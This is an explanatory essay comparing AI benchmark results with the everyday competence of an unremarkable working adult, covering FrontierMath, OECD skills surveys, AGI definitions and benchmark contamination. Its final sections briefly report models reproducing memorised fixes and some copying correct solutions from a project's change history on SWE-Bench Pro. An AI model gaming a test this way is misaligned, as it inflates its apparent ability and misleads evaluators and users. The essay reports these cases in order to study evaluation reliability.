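# Narrow benchmark gains and the competence of an ordinary human: how wide is the gap?

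## What is a benchmark, and what have AI systems achieved on them?

Researchers measure progress in artificial intelligence (AI) mainly with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results, so that anyone can compare AI systems with one another or with people. The tasks might be answering exam questions, labelling photographs or fixing software faults. In 2026 the best AI systems outscore human experts on many benchmarks, and one of these systems has helped to settle a mathematical question that had been open since 1859. Yet the people who build and study these systems disagree about whether any of them could match an adult of quite modest ability who holds an ordinary job, pays the rent and deals with a flooding washing machine. Much of that disagreement is about how much one can infer from a benchmark score.

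### How a benchmark works

Most benchmark results are percentages. FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, is a typical case. Mathematicians wrote the problems, and each has a definite answer, such as a number, that a computer can check. A system's score is the percentage it answers correctly. Epoch AI keeps nearly all of the problems private, because a system trained on a problem and its solution could repeat the solution without working it out.

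A benchmark score depends on how the testers ran the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes test runs from autumn 2025 on the hardest level of the collection, which then had 48 problems. The systems could search the web and run their own code. Epoch AI tested one of them, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro, twice. It solved six problems (13%) each time, but not the same six, so it solved eight (17%) across the two runs. The lower figure measures how much the system gets right on one try, and the higher one how much it gets right when it has two tries.

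OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 problems and their solutions, which raised a question of fairness. Epoch AI held back the other 20. Five of GPT-5 Pro's eight solutions were to held-back problems, which is good evidence that OpenAI's access did not explain the result.

A percentage means more beside a human baseline, the score of a stated group of people on the same benchmark. Who those people were, and how many, matters a great deal. In ImageNet, a yearly contest in the 2010s, a program had five guesses to name the main object in a photograph, choosing from 1,000 categories. For comparison, the organisers had one person practise on several hundred pictures and then label 1,500 more, of which that person missed about 5%. A second person, who had practised less and labelled fewer, missed about 12%. In 2015 a Microsoft program got its error down to about 3.6%.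 It had beaten one well-practised volunteer at a task that included telling apart more than a hundred breeds of dog, but many reports announced that computers now saw better than humans.

Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the top systems score so close to the maximum that the remaining differences between them are mostly noise. This does not show that the systems have mastered the subject. Because a saturated benchmark can no longer separate the best systems, researchers then write a harder one.

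### From one game to many tests

For decades, each famous win came from a machine built for that one contest. In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, a computer that could play chess but not draughts, beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½. The computer examined some 200 million positions a second and judged them by rules that its engineers had worked out with the help of strong players.

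The next wins came from neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting millions of internal numbers until their outputs fit the examples they receive. In 2012 a neural network achieved an error rate of about 15% in the ImageNet contest, compared with about 26% for the runner-up, and within a few years such networks dominated image recognition. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of the board game Go, by four games to one. It had learned from records of human games and then from playing against itself. AlphaGo learned far more for itself than Deep Blue had, but it was just as narrow and could do nothing except play Go.

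Large language models broke this pattern. A large language model is a neural network that developers train on very large amounts of text, and often images, and that produces text in reply to whatever a user types. In its basic training, it learns to predict the next word of a passage. Predicting text well takes a good deal of knowledge about the world as well as grammar, as Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argued to Musser that the range of things one can ask of such a model "becomes open-ended". When OpenAI released its model GPT-4 in March 2023, it published scores on a bar examination for lawyers, university entrance tests and a long list of school subjects, none of which it had specially trained the model for.

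Musser distinguishes how good a system is from how general it is. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but narrow, while the first large language models were general but could barely hold a conversation. On this view, a system can improve a lot in one of these respects and hardly at all in the other.

Language models changed what a test result could be taken to mean. Deep Blue only played chess, so nobody wondered whether its win over Kasparov meant that it could do other work. People use language models for many kinds of task, but each benchmark still tests a limited set of them. A high mark on a mathematics benchmark measures only mathematics, though it is natural to read it as a judgment of the whole model, since people ask the same model about a rash, a tenancy agreement or a recipe.

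By 2026 many of the most striking results came from agents. An agent is a model that takes actions over many steps to reach a goal, for instance by clicking through a website to book an appointment. The model itself only produces text. Software called a harness passes it information, keeps its notes and carries out the actions it chooses.

The harness can affect a score as much as a new generation of model does. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and the model was tested on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, it scored 99.9% with a specialised harness that rival developers could not use, and 62.7% with the standard harness provided by the benchmark's organisers. An agent's score therefore reflects the model and harness together, and means little unless both are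 named.

### Where the best systems stood in late 2026

The best scores on Tier 4, FrontierMath's hardest level, have risen quickly. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best system scored about 5%. GPT-5 Pro scored 13% that autumn. In early 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of the 48 problems, or 31%, against a previous best of 19%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*. No earlier model had solved any of four of those 15 problems.

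In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported on 12 September, in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), that AI systems had solved every problem in the tier at least once and that Epoch AI had declared it saturated. Epoch AI revised the tier between the earliest and latest scores, so they do not come from exactly the same problems, but no plausible revision accounts for a rise from 5% to 97.6% in fourteen months.

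On other benchmarks, AI systems still score below the maximum. OpenAI reported in its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, taking roughly 40 minutes per task. Its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes per task. Without a human baseline, we can't tell whether an office worker would do better or worse than 72.6%.

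Some of the year's best-known achievements were not benchmark results, because no one had an answer to mark them against. The most famous is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann studied the zeta function, which for any number *s* greater than 1 is the endless sum 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* and so on. Mathematicians have a standard way of extending it to almost all complex numbers, which have a "real" part and an "imaginary" part. The extended function equals zero at the negative even integers, and Riemann conjectured that at every other zero the real part of *s* is exactly 1/2. The positions of these zeros determine how the prime numbers are distributed, and many other theorems hold only if the conjecture is true.

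In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described an attempt by Claude to prove the hypothesis. Claude failed but found a new related result. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, released a proof he had developed with Claude. It ran to about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check.

No person could read a proof of that length, so trust in it depends on the checking. As Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains, a small piece of Lean, the kernel, tests each step against basic axioms of logic and rejects any gap. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to turn up in another. Such a checker guarantees only that the proof establishes the statement as typed, so the verifiers also had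 to make sure that the statement was the right one. According to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two independent tools found that it matched the accepted Lean version of the hypothesis. Lean's developers and users certified the proof on 21 November, a day after its release.

The proof followed half a year of other major AI results in mathematics. On 20 May OpenAI announced that an AI system had disproved a conjecture of the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In July Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a claim in algebra, and credited it to Claude Fable 5. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* also lists OpenAI's September solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid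 flow, and the company's release of 706 significant results at once in October. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might arrive in 2050.

These results are harder to interpret than a benchmark score, for reasons that Tao gave in a 2026 lecture. Companies announce their successes and seldom their failures, so nobody knows how many problems the systems tried. Companies also often keep secret the cost and the amount of help from expert users. Alpöge's account shows how hard it can be to divide the credit between the expert and the system. He steered the project towards a promising approach, and Claude then made technical advances beyond his command of some of the mathematics. "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line," he wrote in a note quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge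 solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, is a controlled test of AI models on unsolved problems. It uses 68 problems that were still open in August 2026, out of 652 on a website that collects Erdős's questions. Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, chose them for interest and difficulty. Each of five models had to prove or disprove every conjecture in Lean, with no human guidance and a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 3%, and the other four models solved none. Within a few months of this test, GPT-6 Astra had also scored 97.6% on problems whose answers were already known. Still, solving two open research problems for at most $300 each is beyond nearly everyone, including most professional mathematicians.

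AI models still fail at things that an average adult does without thinking. In 2025, for example, the leading models misread ordinary analog clocks on most attempts. Understanding AI raises the possibility that the skill behind the Riemann proof does not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, in which case a model might solve the hardest problems in the world and still struggle to plan a wedding. This is conjecture, but planning a wedding is a different sort of task from anything in FrontierMath. It means chasing a caterer who does not call back, noticing that two guests cannot sit together and keeping track of a budget for months, and people with no outstanding ability do it routinely.

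## What can a dull but functional human do?

Many people who are not remarkable at anything could plan a wedding. A dull but functional human is a person with no outstanding ability who can still manage daily life and an ordinary job without constant help. Such a person need not be quick, well read or good at exams, and may be below average at most things a psychologist would test. Managing daily life means eating properly, keeping a home, paying the bills more or less on time and turning up to appointments. An ordinary job is one that an employer fills without requiring a degree or licence, and that can be learned at work in days or weeks. A functional person may ask colleagues questions and call a plumber now and then, as everyone does, but doesn't need somebody standing by all day to check each step.

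### A day in a stockroom

Job advertisements leave out most of what a dull but functional human can do, because employers take it for granted. These abilities are easier to see over a single day in the life of Dana, an imaginary stockroom worker at a kitchenware shop.

Dana arrives at eight and remembers that the door code changed on Friday. A delivery of forty boxes is waiting on a pallet under plastic film. She cuts the film without cutting the boxes, taking more care over the ones that hold glass, and checks them all against the delivery note. The note lists twelve boxes of saucepans, but she finds only eleven. She looks behind the pallet, counts again and gets the driver to sign for the shortage before he leaves, because last month nobody did and the shop had to pay.

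Dana's manager tells her, "Stick the blue ones where the Christmas stuff was." She was there in December, so she knows which shelves he means, though a newcomer wouldn't. She also knows that he can't mean the blue lids, because they went out to the shop floor yesterday. The blue boxes are too deep for the shelf, so she puts them on the one below and tells him at lunch.

In the afternoon a colleague spends five minutes showing her the new label printer. She spoils two labels, asks one question and then prints sixty. Tomorrow she will print labels on her own, and by the end of the month she will know that the printer jams when the roll is nearly finished.

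At about four she notices that some cardboard at the back is damp, though nobody has asked her to check. She moves the boxes, finds a dripping pipe and puts a bucket under it. She doesn't know where to turn the water off, so she rings someone who does. All day, she also avoids leaving the pallet across the fire exit or the open knife on the floor.

Dana finds all of this easy and would not call most of it a skill. Yet she has used her eyes and hands almost without a break, interpreted a vague instruction by remembering something that happened months ago, and learned a routine from one demonstration. An office assistant would do less lifting and more reading, but would need the same memory and ability to notice when something is wrong.

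Asking for help and avoiding disasters are the easiest abilities to overlook. To ask for help well, Dana has to recognise that she does not know where the water shuts off, and judge that a leak is worth a phone call while a shelf that is too shallow can wait until lunch. Without that judgement, she would either need constant help or let the stockroom flood. Avoiding disasters is easy to overlook because in most weeks nothing goes badly wrong. A trial of typical tasks would hardly test it, though one bad mistake can cost a shop more than a year of Dana's wages.

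### How well do ordinary adults read, count and solve problems?

The Survey of Adult Skills measures a few of these abilities on a very large scale. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs it about once a decade. In the 2023 round, people aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries and economies did tasks on a tablet that tested literacy, numeracy and "adaptive problem solving", which means reaching a goal in a changing situation when no method is readily available. Scores run from 0 to 500. According to the OECD's *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023*, the average adult scored 260 in literacy, 263 in numeracy and 251 in problem solving.

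The OECD sorts these scores into levels. An adult at Level 1 in literacy can find a fact on a single page, or the right link on a website, when the question points to it fairly plainly. At Level 1 in numeracy, a person can work with whole numbers, decimals, and common fractions and percentages, in one or two steps and with little accompanying text. At Level 1 in problem solving, a person can solve a simple problem with one stated goal. People below Level 1 in literacy can generally follow single sentences and short, simple paragraphs.

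On average across OECD countries, 26% of adults scored at Level 1 or below in literacy, 25% in numeracy and 29% in problem solving. About 18% scored that low in all three, according to the OECD's *Do Adults Have the Skills They Need to Thrive*. Only about 12% reached Level 4 or 5 in literacy, where the tasks involve long, dense texts. The share with low literacy ranges from 10% in Japan to 53% in Chile.

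Most adults at the lowest skill levels have jobs. The OECD's *How many adults have low skills, and why does it matter?* puts 31% of adults at Level 1 or below in literacy, numeracy or both. They typically struggle with basic forms and simple written instructions. About 30% of them are neither working nor looking for work, compared with about 19% of adults with middling skills, and about 8% are unemployed. The rest, more than 60%, work and earn about $20.50 an hour on average, roughly $5 less than adults with middling skills.

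Language explains a little of this. Some immigrants did not speak the language well enough to take the full test, and nearly a third of them had studied beyond secondary school, but they account for less than two of the 31 percentage points. Most low scorers who work probably rely on workarounds, such as asking a colleague to read a letter aloud or learning to tell labels apart by colour.

A dull but functional human probably reads and counts at about Level 1 or 2. The OECD puts the threshold for functioning independently higher, at Level 2 or 3, but that looks too strict as a minimum, given how many people below it hold jobs. Holding a job doesn't necessarily mean managing well, though. In most countries, low scorers report worse health and less satisfaction with life than people with middling skills, even after adjustment for age, gender and migration background.

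### How AI compares on the same skills

AI overtook the ordinary adult at this kind of reading and arithmetic years ago. In 2021 the OECD asked experts whether computers could solve the literacy and numeracy tasks in its survey. The OECD's *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* reports that they thought AI could outperform 90% of adults in literacy and between 57% and 88% in numeracy, and that they expected it to solve both tests completely by 2026. These were judgements rather than test results, but nothing since has made them look too generous.

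Dana's day, however, involved very little of what the survey measures. She read a delivery note and counted to eleven. The computer scientist Ernest Davis points out that human tests are meant to tell people apart or judge whether someone is fit for a role, and that giving them to AI can mislead. Designers of such tests have no reason to include things that almost every candidate can do, such as recognising a wet box.

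The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* makes a broader comparison. Experts rated the best AI systems of November 2024 on nine human abilities, from 1 for problems that computers solved long ago to 5 for everything a human can do. To earn a level, a system had to show most of what the level describes, consistently and reliably. AI scored 3 for language, creativity, vision, and the combined category of knowledge, learning and memory. It scored 2 for social interaction, problem solving, critical thinking, handling objects and robotic intelligence. Language models only just reached level 3 for language because they reasoned poorly, made facts up and did not learn as they went along.

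The OECD has judged that AI reads better than 90% of adults, and has also rated its language ability in the middle of the scale. These findings are consistent because the rating covers reasoning, learning and conversation as well as finding facts in a text. The ratings are also two years old, and some are badly out of date. In 2024 the experts gave AI a 2 for problem solving, but in 2026 AI systems settled conjectures that mathematicians had been unable to resolve for decades.

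Level 5 is also a poor stand-in for an ordinary person. In the OECD's full descriptions of its scales, a system at level 5 in language can learn any language as it goes from a small amount of data, and one at level 5 in problem solving can handle complex problems that span fields such as law and medicine. Dana can do neither. The examples for level 4 in social interaction are attracting a waiter's attention and deciding when to interrupt a group, which she does without thinking. An ordinary adult would probably score many 4s and few 5s on these scales, so a system could miss level 5 on all of them and still be as capable as Dana.

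*The OECD AI exposure measure* (2026) uses the same nine scales to compare AI with whole occupations. It estimates what each occupation requires and subtracts what AI can do to get a "capability gap". According to InvestmentNews' *OECD maps AI's biggest job risks* (2026), the measure covered about 900 occupations, and file clerks, bookkeepers and data-entry workers had gaps at or near zero. Office and administrative support as a whole had a gap of 0.8, the smallest of any large group. The gap was 2.0 for production work, 2.5 for preparing and serving food, and 6.4 for community and social services.

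These figures come from matching descriptions of AI with descriptions of jobs, without testing an AI system as a file clerk. In a small office, the file clerk may also let the electrician in and notice a leak, and a general description of the occupation can easily miss those tasks.

### Why the bar is a floor

Suppose a job has ten tasks, and 60 out of 100 is an acceptable score on each. An AI system that scores 99 on eight tasks and 30 on the other two averages 85.2. A person who scores 70 on all ten has a lower average, but is the only one of the two an employer can leave alone with the job. If the system's weak tasks are spotting leaks and knowing when to call for help, the employer has to pay someone else to do them. That person has to be there all day, because nobody knows in advance when a pipe will leak.

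The system therefore has to reach the minimum on every task, and a surplus on one does not make up for a shortfall on another. If it improved from 99 to 100 on its eight good tasks, its average would rise to 86, but the shop would still need the second employee. The OECD's *Policy use cases for the AI Capability Indicators* applies the same logic. Where AI has every ability an occupation requires, full automation is possible. Where it has only some, the OECD expects people with the missing abilities to work alongside it.

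The example depends on what a score of 70 means. For a person like Dana, it means plain, adequate work with small mistakes, many of which she catches herself. She spoiled two labels, for example, then noticed and reprinted them. If 70 instead meant that a person failed three times in ten and could never correct a failure, the chance of completing all ten tasks would be 0.7^10, or about 3%. The system's chance, calculated the same way, would be about 8%, and no shop would want either of them. A system whose mistakes were larger or went unnoticed could also score 70 and be much less useful than Dana.

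Read too literally, though, the floor would exclude blind adults, who score zero on every visual task. Many of them live alone, raise children and hold demanding jobs. They read with braille or screen-reading software, find things by touch and by keeping them in fixed places, and now and then ask a stranger which bus has just pulled in. So the floor has to apply to what needs doing, whatever ability a person uses to do it. Dana, for example, needs to know what is in a box, and looking at the label is only the usual way to find out.

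Some gaps are much harder to work around. In 1953 a surgeon removed part of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy, and from then on he could form almost no lasting memories of new facts or events. His measured intelligence was above average, he could hold a conversation, and he enjoyed crosswords, but he depended on other people's care until he died in 2008. Written notes were of limited use to him, since he might not remember that there was anything to look up. Molaison would probably have scored higher on an average of mental abilities than many people who run a household by themselves.

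Compensating for a weakness should count for AI as it does for people. If a system sees poorly but can scan a barcode, or forgets everything but keeps good notes and consults them at the right moment, what matters is whether the work gets done. A human minder who checks each step does not count, because the definition excludes constant help. Changes to the workplace are harder to judge, because there is no sharp line between adjusting a workplace and building one around the machine. Employers routinely make adjustments for disabled staff, and it would be odd to refuse any to a machine. But a robot that can work only in a warehouse built around it has not shown that it could take over from Dana.

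### Other proposed bars

Researchers have proposed several other standards for human-level AI, usually as definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level ability across tasks. They differ in whom the system has to match and whether it needs a body.

In 2005, Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, proposed the employment test as an alternative to the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. He held that a system with true human-level intelligence should be able to do the tasks people are paid to do. The sample occupations in his lecture slides include receptionist, computer programmer, financial examiner, housekeeping cleaner and roofer's helper, so the test includes physical work. Nilsson suggested measuring progress by the fraction of jobs that machines could do acceptably.

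No human could pass the whole employment test. Dana cannot do the financial examiner's job, and the examiner might not last long as a roofer. But Nilsson hoped for a general system that people could teach to do one job after another. Dana is closer to that, because she could learn quite a few of the jobs on his list if someone showed her how.

Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, suggested testing whether a machine can go into a kitchen it has never seen and make a cup of coffee, a test almost any adult would pass. The machine has to find the coffee and the mugs, work out an unfamiliar kettle or coffee maker, and clean up or work around whatever is in the way. The Foresight Institute's *AI* treats this test as shorthand for the complexity and adaptability that a robot would need, and Nilsson's test as the fuller version. The coffee test's weakness is that it consists of one task, so engineers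 could build a robot that makes coffee in any kitchen and can do nothing else.

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, defines a series of performance levels instead of a single threshold. An "Emerging" system is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person, and the paper places the chatbots of 2023 at this level. A "Competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. Higher levels require matching the top 10% of skilled adults, then the top 1%, and finally outperforming everyone. The levels do not require physical tasks.

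The "median skilled adult" is a different person for each task, such as a middling accountant for accountancy and a middling translator for translation. A Competent system would therefore have a far wider range than any individual, and in that respect the standard is much higher than Dana's level. But the standard requires this performance only on "most" tasks, so a system could meet it and still fail at something Dana does every day.

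Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, uses the term "minimal AGI" for an artificial agent that can do the kinds of mental tasks people can typically do. He reserves "full AGI" for a system that matches everything human minds can achieve, including the work of the most gifted people. Of these proposals, minimal AGI is the closest to the dull but functional human, because a system would not qualify if it failed at a mental task that almost anyone can be expected to do. It excludes physical tasks such as unloading the pallet.

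The most detailed proposal is *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. To measure this, it uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists built over about a century by studying which test results correlate. The paper takes ten broad abilities from the theory and gives each one 10 points, so a system with all of them would score 100%. It then scores two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

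| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 scored 30 points more than GPT-4, but none of the gain came from long-term memory storage, the ability to take in new information and keep it. Dana relied on this ability for the door code, the Christmas shelves and the label printer. Hendrycks and colleagues require 100% for AGI, so their definition sets a minimum for every ability. But the published total adds the scores together, and a model with no long-term memory storage loses only 10 points. A later model could therefore score 90% and be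 about as unable to form new long-term memories as Henry Molaison was.

A well-educated adult is also a more demanding standard than Dana in some respects. The sample questions cover the shape of the sulfur tetrafluoride molecule and the use of contrapposto (a way of posing a standing figure) in ancient sculpture, and the mathematics goes up to calculus. The standard is less demanding in other respects because it leaves out movement and touch to measure the mind alone.

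A blind professor could not score 100% on it either, because 10 of the points are for visual processing. Hendrycks and colleagues test the underlying abilities one by one partly because people and machines can get through a broader task by compensating for something they lack. This makes sense for finding out what a system is missing, but it is less suitable for deciding whether someone can function, because people often function by compensating.

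| Proposed bar | Whom or what the system has to match | How it combines tasks | Includes the body? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment test (Nilsson) | People in paid jobs of every kind | Fraction of jobs done acceptably | Yes |
| Coffee test (Wozniak) | Anyone who can make coffee in a strange kitchen | A single task | Yes |
| "Competent" in *Levels of AGI* | The median skilled adult | Most tasks | No |
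| Minimal AGI (Legg) | What people can typically do | Floor | No |
| *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues) | A well-educated adult | Ten abilities added up, with 100% required | No |
| Dull but functional human | An unremarkable adult who copes | Floor, with compensation allowed | Yes |

The last row would not require a body if it used a different job. An assistant who works from home, answering email and keeping a calendar, needs hands only for typing. That is a reasonable bar for a language model, as long as nobody assumes that a system that meets it could also handle Dana's morning. Some people say AI has already met one of these bars, and much of the argument over these claims is about which row they mean.

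### Is "human level" a sensible target at all?

A common complaint is that "human level" has no definite meaning because people differ so much. In the OECD's survey, adults at the 90th percentile in literacy score 140 points higher on average than those at the 10th, a gap of almost three of the OECD's levels. A claim that a system reads at human level could refer to either group, so it is better to specify which human, as a description like Dana's does.

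A deeper objection is that humans are not general in the first place. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that evolution made people good at the narrow range of things that helped them survive. Walking feels easier to people than chess, but chess turned out to be much easier for computers, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox. Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best chess player in history, is weak beside a program that is not particularly difficult to write. On this view, people seem general to themselves because they can't perceive what they are unable to do.

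Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have disputed this. They say that it confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a human brain is general in the sense that a computer is, because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt this, and reply that it would hardly matter if it were true, because real people have limited time, memory and attention, and within those limits can manage only a tiny part of all possible problems.

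They conclude that AGI is the wrong goal and propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence" instead, meaning AI that can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do and can also fill in where people are incapable. They judge definitions by whether the goal is feasible, whether it is internally consistent and whether anyone can assess progress towards it. They argue that the "well-educated adult" definition fails on consistency because it presents human abilities as general when they are not.

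Who is right about this matters little to the question of whether AI can match an ordinary person. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that the average educated person can do a wide range of things, but they object to the word "general". A usable bar needs only a stated range of tasks. If the range is whatever ordinary life and work present, general competence means doing those things adequately, and it does not matter that Dana would lose to a chess program or can't navigate by echoes like a bat. This bar is clearly feasible, since hundreds of millions of people meet it, and it is consistent, because it makes no claim about tasks outside the range.

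Assessing this competence is harder. Goldfeder and colleagues object that a definition based on performance leaves testers with an ever-growing list of things to check. Ordinary life does have this problem, since nobody would have thought to list the damp cardboard. Goldfeder and colleagues would rather measure how quickly a system adapts to new tasks, and an ordinary job requires some of that too, as the label printer showed. Employers deal with the difficulty by hiring people for a trial period. They watch how often someone else has to step in during a few weeks of whatever deliveries, muddles and leaks come up, rather than testing a new assistant on every possible task.

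## Why might a high score fail to show general competence?

Employers also use written tests, which are cheaper than a trial period and often work well. Suppose the kitchenware shop needs someone to keep its accounts. Dana's manager gives an applicant, Maya, a bookkeeping test with twenty questions. She gets eighteen right, and he concludes that she can do the job. His conclusion rests on four assumptions:

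- Maya worked out the answers herself and had not seen them beforehand.
- Eighteen is about what she would normally score, rather than her best result from many attempts.
- The twenty questions are a fair sample of bookkeeping.
- Someone who can keep accounts can also do the parts of the job that the test leaves out, such as calming an angry supplier or noticing that the same invoice has arrived twice.

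With people, these assumptions are usually safe. Maya takes the test once, and the manager has kept the questions in a drawer. She may have practised, but a million practice problems would take her 57 years at ten minutes each, eight hours a day. The test doesn't involve suppliers, but people who can do bookkeeping can usually deal with suppliers too, partly because they first had to learn to read, follow instructions and get on with other people. Henry Molaison had above-average intelligence scores and could not look after himself, but this was the result of brain surgery.

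An AI model may have been trained on the test questions and on millions like them, and its developer may have run it on the test a hundred times. It also learned bookkeeping without the ordinary childhood that a human bookkeeper has had, so its skill with accounts is much weaker evidence that it can handle a supplier than the same skill would be in a person.

Psychologists have studied this kind of inference since the 1950s. They call an ability such as mathematical reasoning a construct, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains as something that, unlike height, nobody can measure directly. A test has construct validity to the extent that its scores are good evidence about the construct. Two signs of this are that different tests of the same ability agree (convergent validity) and that tests of different abilities give different results (discriminant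 validity). If five mathematics benchmarks rank a group of models in the same order and a spelling benchmark ranks them quite differently, the five are probably measuring something to do with mathematics.

### Questions that leak into the training data

Developers train language models on text from the internet, which also has many benchmark questions. When those questions end up in the training data, researchers call it leakage, or contamination. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes several ways this happens. A developer may collect the benchmark's own files, or a blog post that works through the answers. Similar questions also appear in datasets for teaching models to follow instructions, and some developers add test questions on purpose to raise a score. Deleting exact copies is not enough, because a paraphrase or a translation can give away the same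 solution.

Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, measured the effect on models with a known amount of leakage. They used published results for 74 copies of Meta's Llama 2. Other researchers had given each copy extra training on one benchmark, using the actual test questions for some copies and only the benchmark's practice questions for others. Xiao and Cheng compared each copy's accuracy on the original questions with its accuracy on reworded versions. A model that has the skill should do about equally well on both, while one that has memorised the questions should do better on the original wording. Rewording can also make a question harder, so they subtracted the gap that the same model had shown before the extra training.

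The copies that had trained on the test questions scored 18.7 percentage points higher on the original wording than on the reworded questions. Only two copies had trained on the practice questions alone, and their gap was about zero (−1.2 points). This comparison missed copies that had trained on reworded test questions. Only a third set of newly written questions detected them.

Xiao and Cheng then applied the method to 47 publicly released models, all from 2024 or earlier. The models ranked in almost the same order on the reworded questions as on the originals, and none moved more than three places. Leakage had therefore not favoured some of these models much more than others. This is reassuring for anyone choosing between models, but it helps little in comparing a model with a person. If leakage added ten points to every model's score, the ranking would still be right, but every model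 would look ten points better against a human baseline than it should.

*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compares leakage with honest training, using three versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. The first was trained on 15,000 ordinary examples and averaged 42.5% across six benchmarks. The second was trained on 10,000 ordinary examples plus three copies of every question in those benchmarks, and averaged 53.3%. The third was trained on 1.2 million ordinary examples and averaged 61.2%. On the 2025 questions from AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest for school students, they scored 21.7%, 40.0% and 60.0% respectively. Leakage raised the average by 11 points with very little training, while a lot of honest practice raised it by 19. A rising score can therefore come from both at once, and the score alone does not show how much came from each.

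Commercial models also show signs of leakage. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software faults from public projects, and for a year and a half developers routinely quoted scores on it when they released a model. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes using GPT-5 to question OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks. GPT-5 had the answers and up to 15 turns per task to draw out what a model had memorized. For the most striking cases, a separate model checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away. All three models could reproduce the original programmer's fix, or the exact wording of the task, for at least some tasks.

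In the same investigation, engineers checked 138 tasks that an earlier OpenAI model had often failed, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one task, the hidden tests only accepted a solution containing a function called "get_annotation", a name that the task description never mentioned. A very good programmer new to the task would probably fail it, while a mediocre one who remembered the original fix would pass. The faulty tasks made up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model with no memory of them would probably have scored below 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, and GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

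OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-Bench Pro. The best score on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Then OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of those tasks were broken too, and the company withdrew its recommendation. Some hidden tests rejected correct work, and others accepted unfinished work. The research firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro in June 2026. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, some models had copied the correct solution from the project's record of past changes.

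*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) calls for every coding leaderboard to come with an audit trail that includes checks for leakage, a list of hidden requirements and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks. This would make scores easier to trust, but even a clean score may not show much about abilities outside the test.

### Practising for the test

A developer can also train a model on tasks that resemble those in a benchmark without using any of the benchmark's questions. This is not cheating, and it can make the model much better at that kind of task, but it makes the score weaker evidence of how well the model does other tasks.

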